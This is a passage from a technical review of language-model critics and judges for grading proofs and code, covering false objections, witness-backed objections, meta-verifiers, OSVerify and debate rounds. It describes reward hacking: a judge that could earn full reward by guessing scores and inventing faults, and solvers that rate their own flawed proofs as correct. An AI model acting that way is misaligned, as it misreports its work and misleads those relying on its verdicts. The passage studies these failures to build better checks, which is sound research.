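| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
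| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

The fullest prompt caused more false rejections than the verdict-only prompt for every model on all three benchmarks. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, though it lowered Mistral's false rejections on all three. The fullest prompt usually reduced false acceptances, but often while adding many false rejections. On MBPP, the largest benchmark, it led GPT-4o to reject 451 correct programs instead of 184, while preventing at most 19 false acceptances.

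Both longer prompts required the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not inform the verdict. The fullest prompt also required further work only after a "no", which may have suggested that a fault was the expected answer. These results therefore do not show that careful reasoning makes reviewers worse. A better design might put the analysis first and request a fix in a separate call, after the judge has accepted the objection. The models tested are also older than those a team would use now, so the size of the effect may have changed.

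Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given in 4,190 false rejections. In nearly half (48.2%), the reviewer claimed a logic error, often without a counterexample. In another 14.1% it invented a requirement, in 13.2% it made a false claim about a boundary case, as in the n = 1 objection, and in 11.7% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Jin and Chen suggest making the reviewer quote the requirement that the code violates, give an input on which it fails, and keep possible risks separate from confirmed violations. They also reduced false rejections by running the proposed fixes, a form of objection check.

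Stronger models raise similar false alarms in economic theory. In Koren's *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results about university grading and GPT-5.5 tried to refute them. The critic's objections included "a substantial fraction of false positives". It treated standard conventions as errors, faulted results for lacking unnecessary generality and overinterpreted degenerate cases.

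It also overturned three claims Koren had believed. For one, it found a counterexample with two students and two courses, which showed that a property held only on average. Koren found that valid objections gave a concrete counterexample or pointed to a specific step that did not follow. This is one economist's experience with one problem, and Koren did not count the false alarms. But the advice matches Jin and Chen's, and both suggest that the critic should support every objection with evidence.

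### Objections with a witness

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, built a whole protocol around such evidence. Their Critique-Resilient Benchmarking is for problems that people can no longer solve or grade in full. People may be unable to check a 50-page proof, but they can often check whether a counterexample refutes one of its lemmas. The protocol works as follows:

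1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
2. The other models try to fault the question or that answer. If the judges uphold even one objection, the question is dropped.
3. Another model, the solver, answers the question. It loses if it gives no answer.
4. The question's author now acts as the critic. It either accepts the solver's answer or submits an objection with a witness.
5. The critic and solver can debate the objection for up to five turns each, and either may concede early.
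6. The models not involved in the dispute act as judges. If they all agree, their ruling stands. Otherwise a person decides, using the objection, its witness and the debate.

The second step keeps a model from winning with an impossible question, because its own answer must survive first. The judges or the person can rule that an objection is upheld, rejected or unresolved, and an unresolved objection removes that contest from the results. The protocol allows three types of claim:

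| Claim | Witness | If upheld | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is incorrect | A counterexample, failed test or contradiction | The solver loses | 2 × 6 = 12 refutes the inference in line 3 |
| The question is ill-posed | Two incompatible readings, or an undefined term | The question is dropped | The problem asks for divisibility by m but never defines m |
| The answer is too obscure to verify | The specific gap that prevents checking | The solver loses | Line 3 gives no reason for the factor of 8 |

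The critic can report the flaw in line 3 as an error or an obscurity. The obscurity claim matters for proofs because a missing argument often has no counterexample. For example, line 3's conclusion is true for every odd n, so no value of n would show that the line is badly justified.

A critic that must give a witness can still raise the n = 1 objection, but it has to claim that 0 is not divisible by 24, which the judge can immediately see is false. If the critic could just complain that the proof neglects "degenerate cases", the judge would have nothing specific to check.

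The critic wins if at least one of its claims identifies a material error, even if its other claims are false. This could encourage critics to list every possible complaint, so the protocol lets judges reject an objection for containing too many claims. No critic triggered this rule in the experiment.

### The experiment and its limits

Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for 352 questions. If the seven other models had attempted every question, there would have been 2,464 answers. The gate left 271 questions, which received 1,819 answers. The critics accepted 1,201 of these answers and objected to 618. The published wins and losses imply that the judges and human adjudicators upheld about 593 of those objections, or 96%.

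Human adjudication took about 90 hours. People ruled on 186 claims, including some from preliminary experiments, which works out at roughly half an hour each. Marro and colleagues then estimated each model's strength from the wins and losses with the formula

P(solver wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d)),

where *s* is the solver's strength and *d* is the question's difficulty. The model correctly predicted 92.2% of results on unseen questions, compared with 64.6% for always guessing the more common result.

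The 96% figure suggests that critics raise few false objections when they may accept an answer and must support their claims. These critics also had to check and revise their objections, up to five times, before submitting them. But about half the solvers were weak models whose answers probably contained obvious errors. The judges were also told to treat a solver's concession as confirming the objection, which is risky. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 sampled correct answers when asked only "Are you sure?"

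Marro and colleagues also tested whether weak models could replace the human adjudicators. Rulings by three of the eight models, including GPT-3.5, produced the same ranking of solvers as the human rulings. With the other five, the rank correlation was 0.976, which means that one neighbouring pair among the eight ranked models swapped places. They conclude that weak models can adjudicate "very reliably".

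The rankings are weak evidence for this. If the models replaced only the people, they ruled on 44 of the 1,897 results used in the ranking, so even poor rulings would have changed little. The eight models being ranked were also easy to rank. Four scored 20% or less on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and the other four scored at least 89%.

The same gap inflates the evidence that the protocol measures mathematical ability. Its rankings correlate at 0.82 to 0.85 with three competition benchmarks. But a ranking that only separated the four weak models from the four strong ones, and ordered each group at random, would already average

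1 − (6 × 20) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.76.

A published example shows how a poor ruling can leave the ranking unchanged. The solver had confused two measures of an operator's size, the trace norm and the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, and admitted the mistake. Five judges upheld the objection. GPT-3.5 ruled for the solver, even though the objection was valid by its own explanation. Marro and colleagues report that all eight models consistently agreed with people on individual claims, which is more relevant to grading than the rankings. Still, a harder test would use solvers of similar strength and include many convincing false objections.

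The protocol does not recheck answers that the critic accepts, so even perfect adjudication would not catch errors among the 1,201 accepted answers. Only one critic, the model that wrote the question, has checked each of them. The solver also wins if its answer is wrong but the critic names the wrong fault. This may be fair in a contest between models, but a team grading proofs should check such a solution again.

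### How many faults, and how much to read

For pass/fail grading, a sensible default is to limit the critic to a few objections, with the most serious first. One fatal fault is enough to fail a proof, and each extra objection gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts each false objection to a correct proof 5% of the time, independently, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95^k for *k* objections, or 14% for three and 40% for ten. A solver that will revise its work needs the full list of faults.

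Asking for the earliest fault, as *FAPO* does, makes the critic's answer easy to compare with a labelled step. But the earliest fault may be a harmless slip, so a critic that stops there could miss the fatal one. For proofs, asking for the most serious fault and its location is safer.

The critic should usually read the whole solution. Chen and colleagues show their critic only the steps up to the one under review, which lets it stop a solver before it builds on a mistake. In a finished proof, however, a later line may supply a reason that seemed to be missing. Numbering the steps lets the critic read everything and still point to a specific place. An instruction along these lines covers most of the choices:

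> The numbered solution below may be correct. Report at most three faults, the most serious first, or write "no fault found". For each fault, give the step number, quote the faulty words, and attach a counterexample, a corrected calculation, or the exact justification that the step lacks. Do not add requirements that the problem does not state. List separately any doubts you cannot support.

The limit of three is a starting point, and a team should test it on its own solutions.

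### Measuring precision and recall on known errors

For a critic, precision is the share of its objections that are valid, and recall is the share of the annotated faults that it finds. Measuring both requires solutions in which experts have marked where the faults are and what is wrong. FindTheFlaws, by Recchia and colleagues, contains five such datasets. In one based on graduate-level science questions, experts checked flawed solutions drafted by GPT-4 and rewrote most of them to make the error subtle but its location clear. The labels give only the first error, so they can show whether a critic found it but not whether its later objections are valid.

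Another dataset, CELS, is better for measuring precision because specialists reviewed every sentence of arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For surgery and Lojban, a sentence counts as flawed if both reviewers objected to it and correct if neither did. The evaluation leaves out sentences on which the reviewers disagreed, about a fifth of the surgery set.

The published precision figures for CELS treat correct sentences as the positive class, so a team has to convert them. On 168 surgery sentences, the majority vote of three clinicians had a precision of 96.7%. The published rates imply these counts:

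| | Clinicians flagged it | Clinicians passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 39 flawed sentences | 35 | 4 |
| 129 correct sentences | 11 | 118 |

The 96.7% is the share of passed sentences that were correct (118/122). For finding faults, precision is 76% (35/46) and recall is 90% (35/39). The clinicians also described the right fault in 33 of the 39 flawed sentences. If objections count only when the clinicians described the right fault, precision falls to 72% and recall to 85%.

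A critic's precision falls when faults are rare, just as a judge's falls when correct solutions are rare. The clinicians flagged 8.5% of the correct sentences. At that rate, a critic checking a 50-step proof with one wrong step would raise about four false objections and at most one valid one. Tests with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps therefore make precision look much better than it will be on long, mostly correct proofs.

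Critics, like judges, can notice that something is wrong without naming the right fault. When reviewers in Jin and Chen's study rightly rejected buggy HumanEval programs, they nearly always described the symptom correctly but identified the type of bug only 44% to 65% of the time. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to decide whether a critic and an expert had described the same error, and warn that this may favour some styles of description. An expert should also read objections that match no label, in case the annotators missed a real fault.

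Even careful labels of the first error leave room for disagreement. On the graduate-level science questions, the best model identified the first error 69.1% of the time. Even when o3 received the correct and flawed solutions, labelled as such, it agreed with the experts on the first error only 78.5% of the time. A critic that scores below 100% may therefore have found a fault but placed it somewhere the experts would not.

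### Training a critic on planted errors

Expert labels are expensive, so Chen and colleagues trained a critic on errors that another model had planted. Their Self-Play Critic starts with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. One becomes a "sneaky generator", which rewrites a correct step as a wrong one. In one example, it changed the base-4 form of a binary number from 1121 to 11121. The other becomes the critic, which tries to tell correct steps from wrong ones.

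To check that the new step is wrong, the researchers have a solver finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They keep the pair only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. The critic earns +1 for catching the error and −1 for missing it, and the generator gets the opposite reward. The training also includes correct steps, so a critic cannot do well by objecting to everything.

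| Critic on PRM800K | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted only | 81.6% | 24.1% |
| After initial training on labelled examples | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| After one round of self-play | 86.1% | 59.4% |
| After two rounds | 76.9% | 74.8% |

Most of the improvement over the prompted model came from accepting correct steps, and much of that gain was already present after the initial training on human-labelled examples. The first round of self-play made the critic more likely to reject steps, and the second restored the balance between accepting and rejecting. For the second round, the researchers had to pair the newer generator with the older critic. When they used the newer critic, the generator fooled it only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games made the critic worse.

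On DeltaBench, which contains longer solutions by other models, the final critic caught only 52.8% of the wrong steps. Planted errors may differ from natural ones, and the method selects errors that stop the solver from reaching the right answer. The method would probably discard line 3 of the divisibility proof, because a solver can still reach the right answer from a true statement with an invalid reason. A team training a proof critic this way would need to add expert-labeled examples of true statements with invalid reasons.

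## Checking that the critic's objections are real

Even a well-instructed critic raises some false objections, and one tuned to find faults can raise many. Naik and colleagues searched for prompts that made a small model good at spotting errors, and some of those prompts led it to flag up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Failing every proof that draws an objection from such a critic would reject many correct ones. A system that uses the critic therefore needs an objection check, a separate ruling on whether each objection is true and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

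### Why one named fault is easier to judge

Ruling on a fault that someone has already named is a narrower task than finding one, because the model has to settle only one question instead of searching the whole solution without knowing what is wrong or whether anything is. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares the two tasks to the work of a human referee, who first suspects a step and then checks whether the error is real and fatal. Nie and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which models often failed to locate a reasoning error but could correct it once told where it was.

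They tested the idea on FirstProof-Eval, a set of 94 solutions to research problems, 35 correct and 59 wrong. The model gpt-oss-120b first judged each whole solution 15 times, and the share of "reject" verdicts was the solution's score. It then judged each of a set of proposed faults 15 times, and the share of rulings that called a fault fatal was that fault's score.

They compared the two tasks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For whole solutions, this is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong solution gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed faults.

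The gap supports the idea but probably overstates the benefit. People labelled the solutions, whereas another model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed faults were fatal. The 0.90 therefore measures agreement between two models, which may make the same mistakes. It also doesn't measure how well the critic finds faults, since the check only judges faults the critic has proposed.

### How a judge can earn full reward with invented faults

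DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues released in November 2025, uses an objection check mainly in training. Its judge also does the critic's job: it reads a proof, lists the faults and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. If *s* is the expert's score and *s′* is the judge's, the judge's reward in the first stage of training was

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

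provided that the answer followed the required format. Nothing in this formula depends on the faults that the judge lists. Suppose an expert gives the unrepaired divisibility proof 0.5 because of line 3. A judge that overlooks line 3, complains that the claim fails at n = 1 and gives 0.5 earns the full reward. Training on this reward could teach the judge to guess scores well and justify them with invented faults.

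To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the judge's written analyses. They then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it names are false and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if every named fault is real, the wording is accurate and the score fits the faults. The judge's new reward multiplies this rating by the other two parts:

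R = R_format · R_score · R_meta

The table shows the reward for four possible analyses of the unrepaired divisibility proof, assuming the format is right and the expert's score is 0.5.

| Faults the judge names | Judge's score | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 3 does not follow | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Line 3 does not follow, and the claim fails at n = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
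| The claim fails at n = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the reward were the average of R_score and R_meta instead of their product, the judge in the third row would still earn 0.5 for a good guess with a false reason.

The last row shows that the meta-verifier catches invented faults but not missed ones, because it is instructed to accept an analysis that names no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the expert's score penalises the judge for missing the fault in line 3. The penalty is mild on a borderline proof like this one, where passing the proof earns as much as finding the real fault and inventing another. Passing a proof that deserves 0 earns nothing.

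*ScalePRM* (2025), which describes a way to train models that grade individual steps, has its second model look for both kinds of mistake. This covers more, but the second model must also re-examine the steps that the first one approved, which loses much of the advantage of checking a single named fault.

### Did the analyses improve?

With the meta-verifier in the reward, the average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training. The judge was apparently giving better reasons for its scores, but the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

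However, the quality ratings come from the meta-verifier, and the judge had just been trained to score well with that model. Some of the rise could reflect habits that the meta-verifier rates highly and an expert would not. Ratings by experts who played no part in the training would be much stronger evidence.

The training by Kong and colleagues, described earlier, avoids part of this problem because their meta-verifier is given the experts' notes and can also penalise missed faults. But this works only for proofs that experts have already annotated.

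Shao and colleagues also used the method on the solver. They had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer tended to mark the proof correct, even when the separate judge easily found flaws. So they made the solver attach a self-assessment to each proof, which had to match the judge's score and identify real faults. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A solver that submits a worthless proof gets 0.24 if it accurately describes the faults and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect.

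### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the solver improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts took longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced them with a procedure that has three settings, *n*, *m* and *k*:

1. The judge analyses the proof *n* times independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives *m* assessments. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
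3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis turns up a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

A larger *n* helps to catch subtle faults. If a single analysis finds a certain fault only 20% of the time, at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it 97% of the time. A larger *m* protects correct proofs. If a single assessment wrongly confirms an invented fault 20% of the time, a majority of five will do so only about 6% of the time. Raising *k* to 2 prevents one mistaken confirmation from failing a proof, but it lowers the chance of catching the subtle fault to 86%. In another 11% of cases, only one analysis finds the fault, and the proof is sent to an expert or removed from the data.

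These figures are illustrative and assume that repeated runs make independent mistakes. If the judge cannot detect a certain kind of fault, all *n* of its analyses will miss it, and the proof will get a label of 1. The next judge will then train on that label and learn that such proofs are correct.

In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that spot checks found good agreement with experts, but they give no agreement rate. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, which suggests that the labels were at least good enough to train on. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparison model without the meta-verifier, so how much it contributed to these results is unknown.

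### How later systems reuse the method

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a general-purpose model whose high-compute version adopted these techniques and reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2025 IMO. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies DeepSeekMath-V2's problem-solving search to a much smaller NVIDIA model. The model writes 128 proofs, analyses each 64 times and revises the best 32. Each proof goes back for revision with eight of its analyses, starting with the harshest. The harshest analyses are the most likely to contain invented faults, so the search depends on training having made such faults rare.

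The olympiad system that Moshkov and colleagues published in September 2026 keeps even less of the method. They trained one model to judge other models' objections, using 52,016 examples of meta-verification, about an eighth of its training data. But the system never runs a meta-verifier when it solves a problem. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the team also dropped the reward for self-assessment and rewarded only the proof.

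The judge that picks the final proof is instructed not to invent objections and to support each one with a counterexample or the exact missing hypothesis, case or justification. Moshkov and colleagues used this instruction instead of a separate check and did not test how much it helps.

The search could work despite many false objections. Its judges accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were perfect, and in a test on 300 mostly difficult proofs, this rule rejected 81.3% of those that a separate jury of models considered correct. A rejected proof went back for revision and could still succeed later, so a false objection usually only caused a delay. In a screening project, where rejection may be final, the same error rate could keep most correct solutions from reaching an expert.

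### OSVerify: a ruling on every objection

OSVerify, which Nie and colleagues published in October 2026, checks objections whenever it grades a solution. DeepSeek's meta-verifier gives one rating to a whole analysis, so an analysis with one real and one invented fault gets 0.5. OSVerify checks each fault separately, so it can keep the real one and discard the invented one.

The critic should propose as many real faults as possible. A model first splits the solution into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again, stopping early if a part is too small to divide. With the default of two rounds of splitting, the divisibility proof would yield seven overlapping pieces: the whole proof, lines 1–2, lines 3–4 and each of the four lines. The critic examines one piece per call but always sees the problem and the full solution. The critic may report no faults. The system then pools the objections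 from all the pieces and merges identical ones.

The call on the whole proof lets the critic catch faults that no single piece contains, such as a missing case. Such faults are common among the errors that judges miss. Of the 112 wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in the study by Kong and colleagues, 25 had structural errors such as incomplete arguments. The critic is allowed to object that a solution is incomplete only when it reads the whole proof, since a fragment would nearly always look incomplete.

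For each objection, the critic must quote the words it challenges, explain why they are wrong and show how the error affects the conclusion. It should not report gaps that a competent reader could fill with routine work. But if an essential step clearly lacks justification, the critic should lean towards reporting it, because its objections are checked next.

The model that makes the objection check, which Nie and colleagues call the validator, leans the other way. Its prompt says that "False FAIL is worse than missed FAIL", so it should let a doubtful objection go. It sees the problem, the full solution and one objection, and chooses one of three labels:

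- **Not real:** the objection misreads the solution, is mathematically wrong or remains unverified.
- **Minor:** the fault exists but is no reason to reject the solution.
- **Substantial:** the fault is a valid reason to reject it.

The validator rules on each objection 16 times. The share of "substantial" rulings estimates the probability that the objection is fatal, and the solution's score is the highest such probability:

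score(solution) = max over objections *e* of P(*e* is substantial)

A solution with no objections scores 0. OSVerify rejects a solution if its score reaches a threshold, which the team sets to keep false rejections under a chosen limit. It uses the maximum over the objections rather than the average because one fatal fault invalidates a proof, even if the other faults are harmless.

### The divisibility proof under the three labels

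Suppose the critic raises three objections to the unrepaired proof.

| Objection | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The claim fails at n = 1, where n³ − n is 0 | Not real | 24 divides 0 |
| Line 1 skips the step n³ − n = n(n² − 1) | Minor | The step is missing, but any reader can supply it |
| Line 3 relies only on both numbers being even, which is not enough, since 2 × 6 = 12 | Minor or substantial | Depends on the standard of proof |

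The wording of the third objection affects the ruling. The validator must restate the exact claim being challenged and check that any counterexample satisfies all of that claim's assumptions. If the critic had written "line 3 is false, because 2 × 6 is not a multiple of 8", the validator should have labelled the objection not real, since n − 1 and n + 1 cannot be 2 and 6. The check would then have missed a real gap because the critic described it badly.

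Nie and colleagues write a short standard for each set of problems, which determines whether the gap is substantial. For research-level work they accept proof sketches, so a gap is minor if the solution states a true claim and gives a sensible route to it. Line 3 would probably pass. Their olympiad standard treats a missing or invalid argument as substantial unless it is routine, so the validator must decide whether the factor of 8 is routine. Line 3 could also pass or fail under the Putnam standard, which allows gaps that a reader can easily fill but not definite mathematical errors.

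Suppose the validator classifies the three objections as substantial in 0, 0 and 11 of its 16 rulings. The proof's score is 11/16, or about 0.69. A threshold of 0.5 would reject the proof and a threshold of 0.8 would pass it. Once the solver repairs line 3, the validator should reject the third objection every time and the score should fall to 0.

### When one false objection sinks a correct solution

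Taking the maximum makes long lists of objections risky for correct solutions, which is the reason given earlier for keeping such lists short. If a critic raises 20 false objections and the validator wrongly upholds each one 1% of the time, independently, the chance that it upholds at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

So a validator that is right about 99% of false objections would still cause nearly a fifth of correct solutions to be rejected. To keep that share at 5%, it could wrongly uphold only about 0.26% of false objections. At the 1% error rate, the share rejected would be lower than 18% if the validator's mistakes tend to occur together, for instance because several objections rest on the same misreading. It can never be higher than 20%.

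This is why OSVerify's critic has instructions not to pad its list. On H2V, a set of 200 olympiad-level solutions, it raised an average of about 3.4 objections per solution. With the same 1% error rate, that many false objections would cause the check to reject about 3% of correct solutions. A team building its own check should run it on solutions known to be correct and record both the share of objections that the validator upholds and the share of solutions with at least one upheld objection, because the first can be very low while the second is unacceptably high.

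The problem also showed up in Nie and colleagues' results. On Putnam100, a set of 50 correct and 58 wrong solutions, they tried to find a threshold that would reject no correct solution. With gpt-oss-120b as an untrained validator, any such threshold also let through every wrong solution. At least one correct solution therefore scored as badly as the worst wrong one, so the validator must have upheld a false objection to it about as consistently as it upheld any real one. Extra rulings average out random mistakes, but not a mistake the model makes nearly every time.

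### Training the validator

Training fixed this failure. Nie and colleagues built 1,687 training examples, each with a problem, a solution and one objection. They assumed that no objection to a correct solution could be substantial, which gave them 903 false or harmless objections. A critic can also attack a wrong solution for the wrong reason, so for wrong solutions they showed the untrained validator a reference answer and kept an objection only if at least three of five rulings called it substantial. This left 784 substantial objections. In training, the validator received a reward of 1 for each correct ruling. For objections to correct solutions, either "not real" or "minor" counted as correct.

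After training, the validator could reject 85.8% of the wrong Putnam100 solutions without rejecting any correct one. Without the filter on objections to wrong solutions, it did worse on all three test sets. On Putnam100, the drop was 4.8 points with false rejections limited to 5%.

The near-even mix of fatal and harmless objections probably mattered too. When Kong and colleagues gave their judge extra training proofs that were mostly wrong, the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 66.1% to 56.8%. They then had models repair faulty proofs and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as correct examples, which raised the share to 81.4%.

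### How many wrong solutions OSVerify rejects

The obvious alternative to OSVerify is voting, which runs the judge alone 16 times and uses the share of "reject" verdicts as the score. The table shows the percentage of wrong solutions each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones.

| Method and model | Putnam100 | H2V | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, gpt-oss-120b | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
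| OSVerify, gpt-oss-120b | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| Voting, GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| OSVerify, GPT-5 mini | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

OSVerify beat voting in every column, though only slightly for GPT-5 mini on H2V. With gpt-oss-120b, an expert reading everything that passed would have seen 52% fewer wrong solutions on Putnam100 and 34% fewer on FirstProof-Eval. In the best result on research-level work, more than a third of the wrong solutions still passed. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose weak models to imitate problems too hard for the model checking them, so a team using current models might do better.

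Training the validator did not help on H2V. Nie and colleagues explain that the untrained validator already upheld nearly all the fatal faults the critic found there. The critic had missed the fault in the remaining wrong solutions, so only a better critic could catch them.

The table's percentages are less certain than they look, because the test sets contain few correct solutions. FirstProof-Eval has 35, so a 5% limit on false rejections allows only one, and one unlucky ruling could move the threshold a long way. Nie and colleagues also chose each threshold using the same solutions they reported results for, which makes every method look better than it would in use. In a fairer test on Putnam100, they set the threshold on 100 other correct solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and 2 of the 50 correct ones, while voting rejected none of either.

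Another weakness of Putnam100 is that its correct solutions are official ones from the competition's archive, while its wrong solutions were all written by language models. A validator could learn to favor solutions written in the official style, especially since 774 of the 903 harmless objections in its training data came from other Putnam problems. That might explain why training added 19 points on Putnam100 but only 4 on FirstProof-Eval, where both the correct and the wrong solutions come from a mixture of people and models. The FirstProof-Eval gain is the better guide to how much training would help on new material.

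Some apparent false rejections may also be labeling errors. When Nie and colleagues reread H2V, they found that 5 of the 42 solutions labeled correct were wrong, and a human expert agreed. One of these solutions concerned a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. It claimed that every interior cut must run all the way across. A counterexample is a square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half then cut vertically, so that the vertical cut stops in the middle of the square.

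### Where the gain comes from

OSVerify makes many more model calls than a single judge, so its advantage could come from extra computation alone. Nie and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of voting runs from 16 to 64, which did not improve voting's results on either Putnam100 or FirstProof-Eval. They also compared the methods at about 128,000 tokens per solution, using the best settings for that budget. At the 5% limit on Putnam100, voting rejected 41.4% of wrong solutions, OSVerify 86.2%, and OSVerify with the trained validator 94.8%. This is good evidence that repeating a single judge cannot replace the separate check, at least for this model.

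Splitting the solution helped, but most of the benefit came from the first two rounds. Extra rulings per objection helped most when the limit on false rejections was strict. On FirstProof-Eval with no false rejections allowed, going from 10 rulings to 30 raised the share of wrong solutions rejected from 38.7% to 56.5% with gpt-oss-120b, and from 13.6% to 52.3% with GPT-5 mini. At a 10% limit, a few rulings worked nearly as well as many.

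On H2V, the whole process used about 187,000 tokens per solution, roughly half of them for the validator's 16 rulings on each objection. A team with limited compute could have the validator rule a few times on each objection and add more rulings only when the first few disagree, though Nie and colleagues did not test this.

The validator can also check objections from other systems, such as block verification (*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, 2026), which rewrites a proof as self-contained parts and checks each one. Block verification has its own objection check, but that check may dismiss an objection only by quoting reasoning from the original proof that the rewritten version lost. It may not dismiss an objection for being mathematically wrong. This suits a system whose false alarms come mainly from the rewriting, but it cannot catch a mistake like the n = 1 objection.

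On H2V, Nie and colleagues found that block verification with plain voting could not reject any wrong solutions without also rejecting a correct one. When OSVerify's validator ruled on the objections, the method rejected 92.6% of wrong solutions without rejecting any correct ones. The gain was much smaller when up to 5% of correct solutions could be rejected, from 89.6% to 94.4%, which suggests that a few persistent false objections had caused most of the problem.

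### Use on research papers

Nie and colleagues then ran OSVerify with stronger commercial models on 11 research preprints from OpenAI, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. In every preprint, it found mistakes that OpenAI's own models had overlooked, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. Every paper's main conclusion survived correction. Finding such mistakes is useful to an author, but a pass/fail check that treated every real mistake as fatal would have rejected all 11 papers even though they were essentially right.

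They also used OSVerify with an AI agent that solves mathematical problems to work on relative Langlands duality, a set of conjectures linking number theory and geometry. OSVerify judged the agent's attempts as it worked, and the agent proved three statements that had been open. Two concern an object called the Plancherel algebra, and the third is a relation that mathematicians had proved only under extra assumptions. OSVerify passed the final proofs, and experts later confirmed them.

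In a third case, OSVerify reported a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. The human authors had missed it, and so had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro in 12 rounds of review.

These cases show that the method can find errors that matter to specialists. They give less evidence of how often its objections are false, because Nie and colleagues report the confirmed mistakes but not how many objections experts had to read and dismiss. They also did not run the Langlands agent without OSVerify, so the agent might have found the same proofs with a simpler check. One of OSVerify's developers, Shurui Liu, also worked on the Langlands proofs and the Manin paper. Authors who know both the mathematics and the tool can probably recognise a false objection faster than an outside team could.

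## Deciding how many attack rounds to run

After the critic's first statement, the judge can give its verdict, or the solver can reply and the critic can attack again. One attack round is usually enough for grading solutions that already exist. More rounds sometimes help when the team uses the judge's scores to choose between solutions or to train the solver, because both uses favour solutions that benefit from the judge's mistakes.

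### Grading solutions that already exist

Elasky and colleagues tested the effect of rebuttals by removing them. In one version of their debates, the judge received only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the other, it also received the later speeches from both sides. They made the same comparison for a solver with no opponent. The scores are macro-F1.

| Judge | Task | Critic's opening only | Opening and rebuttals | Answer alone | Answer and solver's defence |
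|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.719 | 0.766 |
| Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.761 | 0.773 | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.641 | 0.535 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.727 | 0.746 | 0.750 | 0.682 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.777 |
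| Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.729 | 0.741 |

Rebuttals raised the score in four rows and lowered it in four, and on average the score fell by less than half a point. In the three code and logic pairings where debate had clearly helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of solutions.

Replies may be able to do more than they did in these debates, because the rules limited them. Both sides wrote their speeches at the same time in each round, so neither could answer the other within that round. They also had to keep their positions, so a critic could not withdraw an objection that the solver had refuted.

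Rebuttals could also lead the judge to reverse a correct verdict. Elasky and colleagues looked at cases where the solver and critic both correctly considered a program sound, but the judge passed it after the critic's opening and then rejected it after the rebuttals. The judge had often invented its own counterexample, sometimes with arithmetic errors, and used it to overrule both sides.

Extra speeches lowered the score most when no critic opposed the solver, by 7 to 11 points in all three mathematics rows. If a system lets the solver argue for its solution, it should also let a critic respond.

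Two studies of other tasks also found most of the benefit in the first round. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) measured how well a small model judged whether chatbot outputs were unsafe, using κ, an agreement score that corrects for chance. κ was 0.571 without debate, 0.696 after one round, 0.733 after three and 0.722 after five, so about three quarters of the gain achieved by round three came in the first round. *ARGORA* (2026), which describes a system that organises arguments between models, compared one, two and three rounds of discussion. One round often gave the best accuracy, and two or three rounds took longer without consistently improving it.

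### Why choosing the highest score can backfire

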